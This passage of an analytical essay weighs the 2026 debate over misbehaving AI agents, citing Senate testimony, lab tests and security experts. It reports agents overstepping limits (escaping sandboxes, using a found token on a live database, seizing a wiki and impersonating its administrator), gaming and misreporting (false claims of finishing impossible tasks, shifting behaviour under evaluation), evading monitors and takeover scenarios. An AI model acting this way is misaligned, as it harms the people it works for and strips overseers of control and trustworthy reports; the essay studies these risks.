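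A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so its staff can sincerely want a slowdown and still keep racing. Senators raised the same problem about countries at a hearing on September 30. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Joni Ernst doubted China would pause if the United States did, but Ruben Gallego found it hard to believe that China, which restricts the internet so severely, would let uncontrolled agents loose.

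### The case for ordinary engineering

Many security specialists see the incidents as familiar failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* (McKerchar, 2026) that the attacks Anthropic disclosed in July relied on weak passwords, reused credentials and services that required no login. Human intruders and AI agents use the same techniques, so "the controls that stop one stop the other." Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* accepts that OpenAI may have needed to remove safeguards for its test, but argues that the company should then have relied more on other controls.

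An attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, supports this view. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told the senators that an AI system had directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

Some critics also object to describing the agents as rogue. "Was this really running amok? No," the security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Breunig, in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains that news coverage plays up the models' agency and hides the choices of the people who train them. Cotra told Axios that developers, researchers and governments need common standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. Breunig and Cotra both trace the behaviour to how developers build their models, and differ mainly in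 how alarming they find it.

Cotra disagrees with the security specialists because she thinks containment alone won't last. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls it a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes. In July, OpenAI blocked the known routes to the internet and agents found another within days, which supports her view. McKerchar values models' own restraint as an extra layer on top of containment, and was encouraged by the Anthropic model that stopped once it recognised a real target. But in Anthropic's later reruns, that model backed off only 5.5 percent of the time, which removes most of the reason for encouragement.

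Developers add that released products have safeguards the tests lacked. OpenAI's estimate of a hundredfold reduction in harmful actions is the best figure supporting this argument, but it comes from the company's own preliminary experiments.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially careful where mistakes could do serious harm. An agent would have to work reliably in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. Meanwhile, companies could use controls that don't require a perfectly aligned model, such as least privilege, audits and fail-safes.

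Casper and Mindermann report that doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding back their use, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but also that releases of new agents have accelerated sharply. The idea that agents must first earn trust also fails when nobody decides to trust them. At PocketOS, for example, the agent reached the live database with a token it happened to find.

AI companies are adopting agents especially fast. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), the head of Apollo Research cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Cotra and Christiano expect an AI takeover to begin inside AI companies, where slow adoption elsewhere in the economy gives no protection.

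### What each party has at stake

Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in how it turns out.

| Party | Interest | Likely effect on its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Needs companies' goodwill to get access, but its work matters more if the risks are serious | Could push either way |
| Christiano | Leads an alignment nonprofit and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen | Could push either way |
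| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Work for the companies a slowdown would affect | Prefer a slowdown that also binds competitors |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Sell agents | Confidence in their products' safeguards |
| Sophos and Recorded Future | Sell security products and services | Confidence in conventional security |
| Apollo Research | Sells Watcher, a monitoring product | Emphasis on the need for monitoring |
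| Narayanan and Kapoor | Have built reputations as critics of AI hype | Doubt about dramatic forecasts |

An admission against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Altman had little to gain from saying that AI development may have to slow down, and METR had little commercial reason to rate the July models' risk as low.

### Do incidents in tests predict ordinary use?

People who play down the incidents point to the unusual conditions. The agents were doing hacking exercises, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work, as Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* notes. Forrester still expects the underlying fault to appear elsewhere, because agents can pursue authorised goals by unauthorised means when an evaluator rewards the outcome and ignores how they reached it.

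Cheating rates vary greatly with task difficulty. Developers report far less cheating than METR's 80 percent, because most of the tasks they set are possible. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29 percent of samples when OpenAI tested it. So how well a test predicts ordinary use depends largely on how often ordinary work is impossible, or looks impossible to the agent.

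Evaluation awareness makes the comparison even harder. Christiano said in a lecture that models are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Experts can't yet settle the size of the gap from ordinary use, because the public record is incomplete. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that companies may never report many incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. The agents were imitating one of the wiki's administrators by May 26, but the public learned of it only around the start of September.

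The tendency to overstep probably carries over to ordinary work, since the agent at PocketOS overstepped during a routine task. But ordinary work probably won't lead to an attack on the scale of the Hugging Face one, because few companies run thousands of agents on tasks that many of the agents can't complete.

### Do safeguards improve as fast as abilities?

Researchers can measure the growth of capabilities on a single scale, such as METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, but they have no such scale for safeguards. Hobbhahn argues that capabilities are outpacing alignment, citing the fact that Claude sped up a piece of training code threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. Those numbers show rapid progress in capability, but the comparison also requires a measure of progress in alignment.

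The available measures of safeguards show both improvement and decline. In Anthropic's rebuilt sandbox scenario, escape attempts fell from 59 percent of runs for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1, about three months later. But the rate of false claims on the impossible task rose sharply with GPT-5.5, from 7 percent for the previous model and 10 percent for the one before that. Developers can evidently fix a fault quickly once they have found it, but a new model may bring it back or add others.

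Some safeguards may also stop working as models change. Chain-of-thought monitors work only if the model's reasoning is readable. When Gallego asked how long it would be until AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He knows of no reliable technical solution.

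Safeguards also have to keep up with the growing amount of work that agents do. Casper and Mindermann report that revenue from the most advanced models grew in a year to more than five times its earlier level. If the number of tasks given to agents grew as much, failures per task would have to fall by at least 80 percent just to keep the total number of failures constant. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of tasks, but the price of a given level of ability has been falling, so the number of tasks may well have grown faster than revenue.

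Automated research could make the gap harder to close. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, estimates about a 50 percent chance that AI companies will automate their own research by the end of 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he compares the people left in charge to a board of directors that depends on explanations from an all-AI workforce. The same automation could speed up work on safeguards, but people would need a way to check the results, and they already struggle to check an agent's ordinary work.

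### Rare disasters or everyday losses

The two camps also worry about different kinds of loss. As an invented example, suppose that agents cause 1,000 small accidents a day at an average cost of $500, or about $180 million a year, and that there is some chance of a single accident costing $10 billion. If the large accident has a 10 percent chance each year, it costs an average of $1 billion a year and deserves most of the attention, but if the chance is 0.1 percent, it costs $10 million and the everyday accidents matter far more. The two losses are equal when the chance is about 1.8 percent, and no test can distinguish 1.8 percent from 0.1 percent for an accident that has never happened.

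The harm from a takeover of the kind Christiano describes can't sensibly be measured in money, so even a small probability of one can outweigh all the everyday losses. Sceptics distrust this reasoning because the whole answer then depends on a speculative number. They would spend the money on failures that companies can observe and learn from.

Some measures reduce both kinds of loss. Narrow permissions, for example, would have saved PocketOS's database and would also make a hidden deployment harder to start. Other measures reduce only one kind, such as backups, which can restore a deleted table but don't help when a group of agents has taken control of a developer's monitoring.

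Legal liability has a similar limit, because no company can pay out more than it owns. The hearing's chairman, Josh Hawley, summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it", and the law professor Paul Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Both ideas would give companies a good reason to prevent losses they could pay for, but little extra reason to prevent losses many times larger than their assets.
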